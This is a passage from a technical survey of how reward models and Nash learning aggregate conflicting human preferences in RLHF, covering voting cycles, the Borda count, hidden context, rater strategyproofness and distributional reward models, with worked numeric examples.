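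The theorem avoids this by fixing the panel and letting the number of answers grow, but its Luce bound is very weak for panels of ordinary size. For three raters and equal weights, it guarantees at least a 50% chance of a cycle only once there are about 450 answers. For 40 raters, the number OpenAI hired for InstructGPT, the same guarantee takes more than 10³¹ answers. The comparison with impartial culture shows that the true probability is higher, but the bound doesn't determine how much higher.

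Under impartial culture, where each rater is equally likely to hold any ranking, the chance that majority preferences among three given answers form a cycle rises from 5.6% with three raters to about 8.8% with very many. But the majorities become tiny as the panel grows. With m raters, a pair's split typically differs from 50–50 by about 0.5/√m, which is half a percentage point for 10,000 raters. In the population itself, every pair is tied, so equal scores represent the group's preferences exactly.

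A cycle persists in a large population only if blocs of people hold conflicting rankings. If a third of the population holds each of the three rankings in the earlier Condorcet cycle, every majority is two to one, no matter how many raters take part. Neither version of the model has such blocs, because all raters draw their rankings from the same distribution. How often real preference data contain large cycles is an empirical question.

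### One cycle among many answers

Even a real cycle may do little harm. A score for 159 answers orders 12,561 pairs, and a single three-cycle forces an error on only one of them. The cycle may also involve answers that the trained model would never give. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, majorities of 51% to 54% form a cycle among three answers, while a fourth answer beats each of them. The fourth answer is the Condorcet winner, and a score can rank it first however it orders the other three.

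Having no Condorcet winner is more serious, because whichever answer the score puts first, a majority prefers some other answer. Liu and colleagues show that with m raters and n answers, the chance of a Condorcet winner shrinks roughly as n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉), ignoring logarithmic factors, where ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m rounded up. For three raters this is 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of answers roughly halves the chance. For large panels it approaches 1/n. The result holds when rankings are uniformly random or follow a Luce model with weights within fixed bounds.

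This too depends on the panel being small. Suppose one answer has three times the weight of each of 100 rivals. Then 75% of the population prefers it to any given rival, so it is the population's Condorcet winner by a wide margin. Yet it beats all 100 rivals in fewer than one in twenty panels of three raters, because with so many rivals there is nearly always one that at least two of the three raters prefer.

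### What an imperfect match costs

An exact match is harder to achieve. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* measures the shortfall as excess loss, which is the loss of a fitted score minus the lowest possible loss. A model would reach that lowest loss if it predicted the raters' true preference share on every pair. The excess loss is an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

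A reward model does not score text directly. It first turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers, called a representation, and then computes the score from that. Two answers with the same representation must get the same score. The paper splits the excess loss exactly into two parts:

- Embedding loss is the cost of treating different answers as the same. It compares the raters' true shares with the average share over all pairs that the representation cannot tell apart.
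- Agreement cost is the cost of disagreement that no score can fit. It compares those averaged shares with the shares that the score predicts.

Nothing is left over, because the score depends only on the representation, so averaging over indistinguishable pairs does not change its predictions.

Take the two-to-one cycle, with the answers numbered so that 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1. An exact match needs a score gap of log 2, about 0.69, at each step. The three gaps would add up to 3 log 2, about 2.08, but the gaps of any score add up to zero round a loop. The best fit, as noted earlier, predicts 50% for every pair. The cost is

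(2/3)·log((2/3)/(1/2)) + (1/3)·log((1/3)/(1/2)) ≈ 0.057 nats

per comparison between two different answers. The lowest possible loss is 0.637, so the cycle raises it by about 9%.

The paper also describes each answer with two yes-or-no features: (1, 0) for answer 1, (0, 1) for answer 2 and (1, 1) for answer 3. A representation with both features distinguishes all three answers, while one with only the first feature gives answers 1 and 3 the same value.

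| Cost per comparison (nats) | Both features | First feature only |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding loss | 0 | 0.057 |
| Agreement cost | 0.057 | 0 |
| Total | 0.057 | 0.057 |

Merging answers 1 and 3 hides the cycle because, on average, the merged pair ties with answer 2. The disagreement no longer counts as a failure of the score, but the score's predictions are no better.

The paper's loss averages over answers drawn independently, so a third of the comparisons pair an answer with itself and add nothing to the average, which lowers the true value to 0.038. In this case, the paper's general lower and upper bounds on the agreement cost are 0.012 and 0.040, so the upper bound is nearly exact and the lower bound is about a third of the true value.

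How well a single score fits a group depends much more on the size of the majorities than on whether they form a cycle. Fitting one score to a cycle of 51% majorities adds about 0.0002 nats of loss per comparison, almost 300 times less than for the two-to-one cycle. If m raters rank the answers uniformly at random, giving every answer the same score adds about 1/(2m) nats on average, or 0.013 for 40 raters. The five-rater profile has no cycle, yet its Bradley–Terry fit adds 0.111 nats, nearly twice as much as for the two-to-one cycle, so a poor fit is not evidence of a cycle.

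### Can a richer representation make the fit worse?

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* concludes that both the smallest and the largest representations can be suboptimal, because a richer one reduces embedding loss but exposes more disagreement. This does not follow for the best-fitting score. If the richer representation contains everything in the coarser one, any score available under the coarser one is still available, so the lowest achievable total loss cannot rise. The paper proves that as the representation grows, a lower bound on the embedding loss falls and a lower bound on the loss from disagreement rises, but both can happen while the total falls.

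The experiments used simulated raters and three real datasets. Jester contains people's ratings of jokes, which the researchers converted to pairwise preferences. Sushi contains rankings of types of sushi, and MT-Bench contains human judgements of chatbot conversations. The researchers used pretrained text encoders to represent the items and fitted one score to each group of items that shared a representation. As the representation grew, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose on all three datasets. The total was often lowest at an intermediate size, but for MT-Bench, the only dataset with language-model answers, the researchers say only that it "may be" lowest there.

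The rise in agreement cost fits the theory. The theory does not explain the intermediate minimum, because the best achievable total cannot rise as the representation gets richer. The researchers fitted the scores by gradient descent with a shrinking step size, which may have stopped short of the best fit when there were many scores to learn. The groupings for the real datasets may also not have been strict refinements of one another. Either way, these results are not a reason to prefer smaller reward models.

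The split also applies to DPO, whose implicit reward is a single score too, but the stated DPO bound is wrong. Under that bound, the embedding loss is at least eight times the mean squared difference between the true and averaged shares. In the example with one feature, that would be at least 0.22 nats per comparison, but the actual loss is 0.057. The correct factor is two, which the paper uses for reward models.

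The paper also considers training the representation and the reward together over several rounds, each time shifting the answers towards those with high rewards. Neither the embedding error nor the frequency of cycles is guaranteed to fall, and the process settles only when all remaining answers have the same reward. In a simulation of ten rounds, the total excess loss rose. This result depends on having no fixed reference model. Each round starts from the previous round's answers, so nothing stops the drift towards high rewards, whereas the KL penalty in the usual objective keeps the model near π_ref.

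### Nash learning: training without a score

If the trouble comes from forcing preferences into one score, developers can drop the score. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a preference model instead. It reads two answers together and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first, so it can record a cycle. They then look for the language model π that does best against its toughest opponent:

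max over π, min over π′, of P(π ≻ π′),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a person prefers an answer drawn from π to one drawn from π′. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing its answers. Because both players have the same options, the solution wins at least half the time against any opponent.

For the two-to-one cycle, the equilibrium gives each answer a third of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors. When the majorities in a three-answer cycle differ in size, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. In Mishra's profile, the majority exceeds 50% by 5 points for conversation 1 over 2, by 25 for 2 over 3, and by 20 for 3 over 1, so the equilibrium gives conversations 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%. These probabilities are not proportional to the raters' first choices, which split 30%, 45%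 and 25%.

Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the equilibrium always gives a single answer exactly when a Condorcet winner exists. If an answer beats every other one, it also beats any mixture that includes the others, so no such mixture can be an equilibrium. Conversely, if always giving one answer is an equilibrium, no other answer can beat it, so it is the Condorcet winner. In the five-rater example, the equilibrium therefore always gives A. It still does when the majority moves C from third place to second, the change that switched the Bradley–Terry model's choice from B to A.

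Liu and colleagues combine this theorem with the low probability of a Condorcet winner and conclude that Nash learning can preserve minority preferences without explicit regularisation. But the earlier objection applies here too. In a Luce population whose weights all differ, the answer with the largest weight is the Condorcet winner, and a preference model that learned the population's shares would lead only to that answer. Liu and colleagues show that when the KL penalty vanishes, RLHF and Nash learning give the same single answer for any group that fits the Bradley–Terry formula. The variety of answers in their result comes from noise in small panels.

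Nash learning also doesn't protect a minority when there is no cycle. If there are two possible answers and 51% of users prefer one, the equilibrium always gives that one. Majority preferences don't show how much users value each answer, so distortion remains a concern.

Munos and colleagues also argue that the equilibrium is more stable than the reward-maximising answer. Their example has three types of rater in nearly equal numbers. Each type holds one firm preference, and the three preferences form a cycle. A slight change in the mix of types changes which answer maximises reward, but the equilibrium still gives each answer a probability close to one third. This stability depends on the cycle, however. With only two answers, a fall in support from 51% to 49% switches the equilibrium entirely from one answer to the other.

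### What Nash learning still cannot do

A real preference model only estimates the share t of a group that prefers one response to another. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) replace t in the game with a distorted value Ψ(t) and ask which distortions do no harm. Roughly, the equilibrium still chooses the Condorcet winner if the model gets the direction of each majority right. More precisely, it does so for every group if and only if Ψ(t) is at least Ψ(1/2) for every t above 1/2 and below Ψ(1/2) for every t below 1/2.

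When there is no Condorcet winner, it is reasonable to require that the equilibrium stay within the Smith set, the smallest group of answers that each beat every answer outside it. If Ψ is continuous at one half, staying within this set also requires Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2). In practice, the model's estimates for the two orders of a pair must add up to one. Shi and colleagues point out that several preference models in use do not guarantee this.

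The equilibrium can favor the wrong answer when a preference model's estimates for the two orders of a pair don't add up to one. Suppose answers 1, 2 and 3 form the two-to-one cycle, and 51% of raters prefer each of them to answer 4. The model estimates the 67% shares correctly but gives 20% instead of 33% when the losing answer comes first. Against an opponent that mixes answers 1, 2 and 3 equally, each of those three wins (50 + 67 + 20)/3, or about 46%, of the time by the model's estimates, while answer 4 wins 49% of the time. The opponent can't improve by switching to answer 4, because that would raise answer 4's win rate to 50%. So the equilibrium always gives answer 4, although a majority of raters prefer each of the others to it. Developers can prevent this by running every pair in both orders and averaging the two estimates of each answer's chance of winning, which makes the two answers'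 chances add up to one.

Shi and colleagues also prove an impossibility theorem about matching a target distribution. For a group that fits the Bradley–Terry formula, the target gives each answer a probability proportional to e^r, so a 51–49 split among raters would become a 51–49 split in the answers. They consider games whose payoff depends smoothly on the ratio of two answers' target probabilities and is constant when both players give the same answer. No single payoff rule of this kind, used for any number of answers, makes the target the only equilibrium for every possible target.

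The last condition is essential, because a payoff that depends on the number of possible answers, n, can work. One such payoff is minus the ratio of the target probability of the opponent's answer to that of the player's answer, plus n when both give the same answer. Developers can't use it, because the number of possible answers to a prompt is enormous and unknown.

The theorem covers the game without the KL penalties that practical versions of Nash learning include. Suppose preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the payoff is the log-odds of winning, r(y) − r(y′), and each player has a KL penalty with β = 1. The game then separates into two ordinary RLHF problems, one for each player. If the reference model gives every answer the same probability, the formula derived earlier makes each player's solution proportional to e^r, which is the target. Real reference models are far from uniform,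 so the same penalty would pull each player's solution away from the target.

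## What does a reward model learn when raters or criteria are mixed?

A developer who keeps a single score still needs to know which score training will produce. Raters differ in income, taste and the instructions they follow, but the reward model receives only the prompt and the answer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects a comparison but never reaches the reward model, and derives how the Bradley–Terry fit combines judgements made in different hidden contexts.

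### Hidden context

In this setup, each answer y has a value u(y, z) that depends on the hidden context z. Each comparison uses a randomly drawn context, and the rater picks the answer with the higher value, or tosses a coin if the values are equal. The pooled labels show only p(a, b), the share of contexts in which a has a higher value than b, with ties counting as half.

The context z can be the rater's identity, because developers pool labels anonymously. It can be the criterion, as in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which mixes comparisons in which raters chose the more helpful answer with others in which they chose the less harmful one. It can be the date, if raters' preferences vary with the season. It can also be the random error in a rater's judgment of each answer, as in the Bradley–Terry model, where these errors follow a Gumbel distribution.

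### Why the fit follows the Borda count

In the five-rater example, the fit ranked the answers as the Borda count does. A short proof shows why this always happens when raters compare every pair of a prompt's n answers equally often, the reward model can give each answer any score r, and the fit includes the small penalty that keeps the scores finite, (λ/2)·Σ r(a)².

For answers a and c, the average loss is −p(a, c)·log σ(r(a) − r(c)) − p(c, a)·log σ(r(c) − r(a)). Its slope with respect to r(a) is σ(r(a) − r(c)) − p(a, c), the predicted share minus the real one. At the best fit, these slopes and the penalty's slope, λr(a), add up to zero, which is the earlier balance condition with a term for the penalty:

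Σ p(a, c) = λr(a) + Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)), summing over every c other than a.

Now count a comparison of a with itself as a tie, which adds ½ to both sides. The left side becomes n times a's Borda count. The right side becomes G(r(a)), where

G(t) = λt + Σ σ(t − r(c)), summing over all n answers.

G is the same function for every answer and rises with t, so the answer with the higher Borda count always has the higher reward. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that these equations determine the rewards themselves as well as their order. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that the reward implicit in DPO has the same order.

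An answer's percentile rank in a context is the share of answers it beats there. Its Borda count is the average of its percentile ranks over all contexts, while its expected utility is the average of its values. A rater's favourite has the same percentile whether the rater slightly prefers it or badly needs it, so the fit gives little weight to extreme values.

Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of reader. The first values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second has the reverse values, and the third values the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33, and medium ones average 1. But if each reader follows the Bradley–Terry formula, the medium summary wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others, so the fitted reward model ranks it first. Halpern and colleagues describe the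 Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable answers over polarising ones, and mention the classic complaint that it rewards blandness. A compromise may well suit a chatbot that serves everyone, but An and Du note that developers apply the Borda count even when they mean to stay neutral.

### When the fit recovers the averages

Siththaranjan and colleagues compare the fit with expected utility because developers would get expected utility if they collected numerical values and fitted them by least squares. This comparison again assumes that values are comparable between people.

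The fit orders answers by expected utility if each answer's value differs from its average by a random amount that is independent across answers and has the same distribution for all of them. If A's average is higher than B's, A wins at least as often as B against any other answer, because their deviations have the same distribution. A also beats B more than half the time, as long as small differences between the deviations can occur. So A has the higher Borda count. The deviations need not follow the Gumbel distribution, so the order can be right even when the Bradley–Terry formula is wrong.

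Real disagreement often breaks this condition. The values raters assign vary more for a divisive answer than for a bland one, and a rater who dislikes one long answer tends to dislike others.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the failure with a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that including the information lowers value by 1 unit for 80% of users and raises it by 10 units for the other 20%. The average gain is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but 80% of comparisons favour leaving the information out. The fitted reward for including it, relative to leaving it out, is log(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.39, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less often, at least when the prompt doesn't reveal the student's income.

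Averaging can let a few people with extreme values outweigh everyone else. If 0.2% of users gained 1,000 and the rest lost 1, the average gain would still be about 1. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### What pooled comparisons cannot show

In the Pell Grant example, the majority prefers the answer with the lower average. But the fit can fail even when every majority agrees with the averages, as in another of their examples:

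| Share of raters | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average value | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 90% prefer B to C, so the majorities rank the answers in the same order as the averages. The fitted reward model nevertheless ranks B first. The Copeland rule, which needs only the same pooled labels, would rank A first.

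No method can always rank options correctly by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited labels. Suppose two contexts are equally common and option A is worth 0 in both. In one population, option B is worth 3 in one context and −1 in the other, which averages 1. In another population, B is worth 1 and −3, which averages −1. B wins exactly half of its comparisons with A in both populations. Any method that uses only comparisons must therefore rank A and B the same way for both populations, so its ranking is wrong for at least one.

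This proof relies on raters who never err, so strong and weak preferences produce identical labels. Raters who follow the Bradley–Terry formula reveal more, because they choose more consistently when the gap in value is larger, but their choices still don't always show whether the information should be included. If the students in the Pell Grant example choose this way, the grant answer wins 0.8·σ(−1) + 0.2·σ(10), or 41.5%, of its comparisons. It would also win 41.5% if the information made every user worse off by 0.34, although including it would then be a mistake.

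Shirali and colleagues prove a similar impossibility for any continuous choice model. It holds even with two equally common groups of Bradley–Terry raters, where the majority always favours the answer with the higher average reward. This is because σ(g₁) + σ(g₂) exceeds 1 exactly when g₁ + g₂ exceeds 0, where g₁ and g₂ are the two groups' gains in reward from one answer over the other. But the majority can be tiny. If one group gains 10 and the other loses 8, the average gain is 1 and the better answer wins about 50.01% of comparisons. Distinguishing this from a tie takes tens of millions of labels on that one pair. The order is therefore not learnable under their definition, which requires a limit on the number of labels that depends only on the average rewards.

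Estimating the size of the average gain is harder still. Procaccia and colleagues prove that any method's error can be arbitrarily large, even with two Bradley–Terry raters and two answers. For example, one answer could win 60% of comparisons because both raters gain 0.41 from it, or because one gains 10 and the other loses 1.39, for an average gain of 4.3. Raising the 10 further hardly changes the 60%, but it raises the average without limit.

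Halpern and colleagues trace the difficulty to the curve that converts the difference in value between two answers into the probability of choosing one. If that probability rose linearly with the difference, the average difference could be calculated from the average choice rate. But the Bradley–Terry curve flattens at large differences, so a rater who values an answer 10 more than the alternative and one who values it 5 more both choose it more than 99% of the time.

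Some voting rules also can't be computed from pooled comparisons. Suppose one of two raters ranks the answers B, A, C and the other ranks them C, A, B. Every pair is tied. Every pair is also tied if the rankings are A, B, C and C, B, A. The raters' first choices are B and C in the first case but A and C in the second, so no method can find the plurality winner from the pooled shares. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, among rules that award points by position in each ranking, the pooled shares determine the result only for the Borda count.

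### Labels that reveal more

Much of the missing information is in how labels from the same person are related. If each user in the Pell Grant example judges the same pair twice, with independent errors, 25.8% choose the grant answer both times, compared with 17.2% in the population where everyone loses 0.34. Repeated choices therefore show how much raters' values vary. Shirali and colleagues use this variance to correct the DPO loss, which brings the result closer to the average but doesn't recover it exactly.

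*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise labels cannot identify the types of raters in a population, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater are enough under some conditions on how preferences are structured. Both results can hold if the proof covers labels that are not grouped by rater, because a ranking of three answers contains three comparisons from one person. OpenAI's rankings for InstructGPT grouped comparisons in this way, but fitting a single reward model to separate pairs does not use that grouping.

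If every type of rater labels every pair, developers can recover the average exactly. For Bradley–Terry raters, the odds that all types choose one answer rather than the other are e raised to the sum of the types' gaps between the two answers. Suppose the Pell Grant users fall into five equal types, four that lose 1 and one that gains 10. The gaps add up to 6, so unanimous votes favour the grant answer by about 403 to 1. Taking the logarithm of those odds and dividing by 5 gives the average of 1.2. But the five types agree only about 0.5% of the time, and Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any DPO-style loss that reliably finds the best model must ignore every vote that isn't unanimous.

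They tested the method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on relabelled HH-RLHF data, with three simulated types of rater who preferred long, short and mid-length text. An ordinary reward model still agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, while DPO agreed on 67.4%. Training on unanimous labels raised these figures to 93.9% and 71.7%. To get unanimous labels, the simulation repeated each vote until all three types agreed, which would be expensive with real raters.

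A forced choice between two answers can also hide that a rater accepts both. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Malaysia's independence, which some people date to 1957, when Malaya became independent, and others to 1963, when Malaysia was formed. In the study, 20 Malaysians judged whether answers were acceptable, with three people judging three answers to each prompt. For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), a majority accepted at least two answers, so choosing one winner would discard an answer that most people accepted. This is weak evidence of cultural disagreement, because participants accepted 65% of all answers, and accepting that share at random would produce the same pattern for about 80% of prompts.

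### Which answers raters compare

The Borda proof assumed that raters compare all pairs equally often. In practice, developers sample answers from a model, so common answers appear more often as opponents. The same proof works if each opponent's term is weighted by how often that opponent appears. The fitted reward model then orders answers by their win rate against a randomly sampled answer, and changing how answers are sampled can change the order even with unlimited labels.

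In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one type of rater values answers A, B and C at 6, 1 and 4, and an equally common type values them at 3, 9 and 4. B has the highest average, at 5, followed by A at 4.5 and C at 4. If the developer samples A and B equally often, the fitted reward model ranks B first when C makes up 2% of the sampled answers, but A first when C makes up 4%. The ranking switches at about 3.7%, with the raters' preferences unchanged.

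One study estimated how much different political groups valued each option in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys. Changing how often each option served as an opponent could alter the Borda order for 306 questions, or 20%, and the top option for 136. In half of the affected cases, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough. On one question about buying an electric car, the Borda count put a lukewarm option first that was no group's favourite, while a firm no had the highest average value. These are survey options with estimated values, so the 20% figure doesn't show how often chatbot training goes wrong.

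The proof also assumed that the reward model can score each answer freely. A neural network cannot, because its scores all depend on the same parameters, so the Borda order holds only approximately. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this in a simulation where the answers are numbers from 0 to 1. An answer below 0.8 is worth its own number, and any other answer is worth either twice its number or nothing, with equal probability, so every answer's average value equals its number. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count rather than the averages. The answer 1.0 has the highest average value, but its Borda count only equals that of 0.45.

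### Why raters may misreport

Raters can raise one answer's rank by lying about other answers, as in the five-rater example. In the table above, A moves into first place if slightly more than a sixth of the raters who prefer A falsely choose C over B. This lie raises the average value of the top answer from 2.8 to 6, but other lies can lower it.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who want to steer the final model. It shows that raters can gain by lying even under methods designed for diverse raters. With one such method, a single rater can reduce the group's average value almost to zero by exaggerating a preference about a feature nobody cares about.

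Removing every incentive for raters to lie can also make the trained model much worse for them on average. Kleine Buening and colleagues show this using the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. As they state it, a voting rule that nobody can manipulate must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two alternatives. Following one of k raters may give the other k − 1 no value. In the worst case, any training method that gives raters no reason to lie therefore achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average value, which is 2.5% for 40 raters.

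One compromise is to fit a separate reward for each rater and take the median, with a cautious allowance for estimation error. A rater already above the median gains nothing by exaggerating further. Under additional assumptions, the benefit of lying shrinks as the number of labels grows, and the model approaches the best average value as raters and labels increase. That guarantee cannot cover lopsided groups. In the Pell Grant example, the median user loses 1, so hiding the information would also have the higher median reward.

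All of this assumes that raters care about the resulting model. Contractors paid per comparison may have little reason to lie, but an organised group of users who rate answers in a public product might have a strong one.

### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a way to detect hidden context, which they call distributional preference learning. Their reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. In the mean-and-variance version, each answer has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers a to b is

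Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The categorical version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. Both train on ordinary comparisons. A wide spread pulls the predicted result towards 50% against any opponent, so training gives a wide spread to answers that sometimes beat good answers and sometimes lose to poor ones.

The impossibility theorem still applies to this method. If the grant answer wins 20% of its comparisons, any pair of normal distributions that fits this share gives it a lower mean than its alternative. The model also draws the two scores independently, whereas a real rater's circumstances affect both. Siththaranjan and colleagues do not establish when the estimated spreads are correct.

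They tested the method on HH-RLHF, where the hidden context was the criterion. Most prompts in the harmlessness half tried to provoke harmful behaviour, so a reward model could infer the criterion from the prompt. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the human raters, it agreed with their labels 63% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B reward models and had them score 187 pairs of answers, one safe and one unsafe, to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

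| Reward model | Training labels | Unsafe answer preferred | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

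Helpfulness accuracy is the share of harmless test prompts on which the model gives the higher score to the answer that raters found more helpful, so chance is 50%. The risk-averse versions judge each answer by the 1st percentile of its predicted scores. A jailbroken answer tends to be helpful but harmful, so its predicted scores are widely spread and their 1st percentile is low.

The improvement comes from the risk aversion. When answers were ranked by average score, both distributional models scored the unsafe answer higher more often than the single-score model did. The risk-averse categorical model scored it higher in 25 of the 187 pairs, compared with 47 for the single-score model, and its helpfulness accuracy was two points lower. Risk aversion protects people whom an answer would harm, but it doesn't help a minority who would benefit greatly. In the Pell Grant example, the worst outcome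 is −1 if the information is included and 0 if it is left out, so a risk-averse model would leave it out too.

To measure hidden context across a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues use r², the share of the variation in scores that the answers explain. For the mean-and-variance model, r² was 0.89 on helpfulness labels, 0.77 on harmlessness labels and 0.53 on both together. For the categorical model, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Mixing the criteria lowered r² for both models, but the mean-and-variance model's r² on the mixed labels was the same as the categorical model's on harmlessness labels alone. r² is therefore useful for comparing datasets under the same model, but a single value is not very informative.

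The researchers tested only reward models and did not train a chatbot with them. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) reports training one, an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 model, on HH-RLHF data against a distributional reward model, once to maximise the expected reward and once with a penalty for risk. The penalty raised the estimated scores between the 5th and 25th percentiles. But the same reward model guided the training and produced these estimates, so they don't show whether people would have found the worst answers any better.

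Distributional models can also identify which answers divide people. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) tests reward models trained on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets that record disagreement between raters. Single-score models gave similar rewards to answers that raters agreed on and answers that divided them, while distributional models could tell them apart. On HelpSteer2, the models that did this best were trained on the raters' full five-point judgements, which show both which answer each rater chose and how strongly they preferred it.

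## Can the fitted reward overrule a majority or a unanimous preference?

Flagging disagreement does not settle whose preference the reward should follow. Voting theory has two modest requirements for this choice. Pareto optimality is the unanimity condition from Arrow's theorem, and pairwise majority consistency requires the reward to reproduce any ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair. Whether a Bradley–Terry fit meets these requirements depends partly on whether the reward model can score each answer freely.

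### When each answer has its own score

When raters compare every pair equally often, the Borda order already implies that an unrestricted fit respects unanimity. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020), in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, proved a version that doesn't need equal numbers of comparisons. Suppose answer A wins most of its direct comparisons with answer B and, against every other answer, wins more often and loses less often than B does. Then the fit never scores A below B. If it did, swapping the two scores would make the recorded choices more probable, so the original scores could not have been the best fit.

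A simpler condition, that A must score at least as high as B whenever no label favours B over A, is too strong when the labels form a cycle. With 100 labels for A over B, one for B over C and one for C over A, it would force all three scores to be equal, although the evidence for A over B is far stronger than the evidence for the other two preferences.

Majority preferences get less protection than unanimous ones. In one of their examples, the labels favour A over B by 3 to 2, A over C by 3 to 2, and B over C by 10 to 1. The majority ranking is A, B, C, but the Bradley–Terry scores are 0 for A, 0.32 for B and −1.26 for C, which puts B first. The method has the desirable property that an extra label for B over C raises B's score relative to every other answer, and here that lifts B above A. If B has lost to C once and the other labels stay the same, B ties with A at four wins over C and ranks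 above A with five or more.

Noothigattu and colleagues drew random datasets in which the majorities ranked three answers consistently, and the Bradley–Terry fit disagreed with the majority ranking in 16.6% of them. If raters compare every pair equally often, the fit follows the Borda order, and the exact rate is one in six. The draws treated every majority size between 50% and 100% as equally likely, so the rate in real data could be higher or lower.

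The five-rater example fails in the same way. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), which uses colours instead of answers, calls the result counterintuitive. Noothigattu and colleagues do not consider such cases pathological, because the fit overrides a slim majority to respect a strong one. A 3–2 split over A and B is weak evidence that A is the better answer, while a 10–1 split over B and C is much stronger evidence about B, and pairwise majority consistency ignores this difference.

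### When answers share features

The swap in the Pareto proof changes two scores and leaves the others fixed, which a real reward model cannot do because its scores share parameters. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, called linear social choice. Each answer is represented by a list of numbers, its features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. Each rater ranks the answers by their own weighted sum of the same features, so a linear reward could match any single rater perfectly.

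The counterexample uses two features, which can stand for detail and warmth. Answer D is at (2, 1), E at (1, 1) and F at (0, 0). Suppose three raters have weights (1, 1), so they value detail and warmth equally, and two have weights (−1, 0), so they dislike detail and don't care about warmth. From best to worst, the first three rank the answers D, E, F, and the other two rank them F, E, D.

With only these answers, the best fit has a weight of 0.27 on detail and none on warmth. Each step down in detail lowers the reward by the same amount, which suits a group that splits 60–40 on every pair, so giving warmth any weight would not improve the fit.

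Ge and colleagues then place a near-copy beside each answer. D′ and E′ are slightly less detailed than D and E, while F′, at (−0.01, 0.02), is slightly less detailed than F but warmer. The three raters prefer F′ to F because it gains more in warmth than it loses in detail, and the other two because it is less detailed. The group still disagrees about every pair except F and F′. Fitting all six answers gives weights of about 0.26 for detail and 0.02 for warmth.

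| Answer | Detail, warmth | Value to the three raters | Value to the two raters | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2, 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.54 |
| E | 1, 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.28 |
| F | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F′ | −0.01, 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.002 |

The fitted reward scores F′ below F, although all five raters prefer F′. It therefore also violates pairwise majority consistency, because the three raters' ranking agrees with the majority on every pair and a linear reward could reproduce it.

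The fit makes this mistake because disagreement limits how large the weights can usefully be. When 40% of raters vote the other way, a large gap between two rewards increases the loss, whichever answer is ahead. Ranking F′ above F would take a weight on warmth of more than half the weight on detail. But D and E are also warmer than F, so a higher weight on warmth would worsen the fit on many disputed comparisons. Correcting the order of F and F′ would barely reduce the loss, because their rewards are so close that the loss on that pair is about 0.69 either way.

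Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, describe this limit as a budget. Comparisons that point in a common direction, or that involve very different answers, have more influence on how the fit allocates it. They show that a budget can cause the violation even without disagreement. In their example, the weights have a fixed total size, and a single rater cares mainly about warmth and slightly about detail. If two of the three comparisons involve large differences in detail and the third involves a tiny trade of detail for warmth, the best fit puts nearly all the weight on detail and gets the third comparison wrong.

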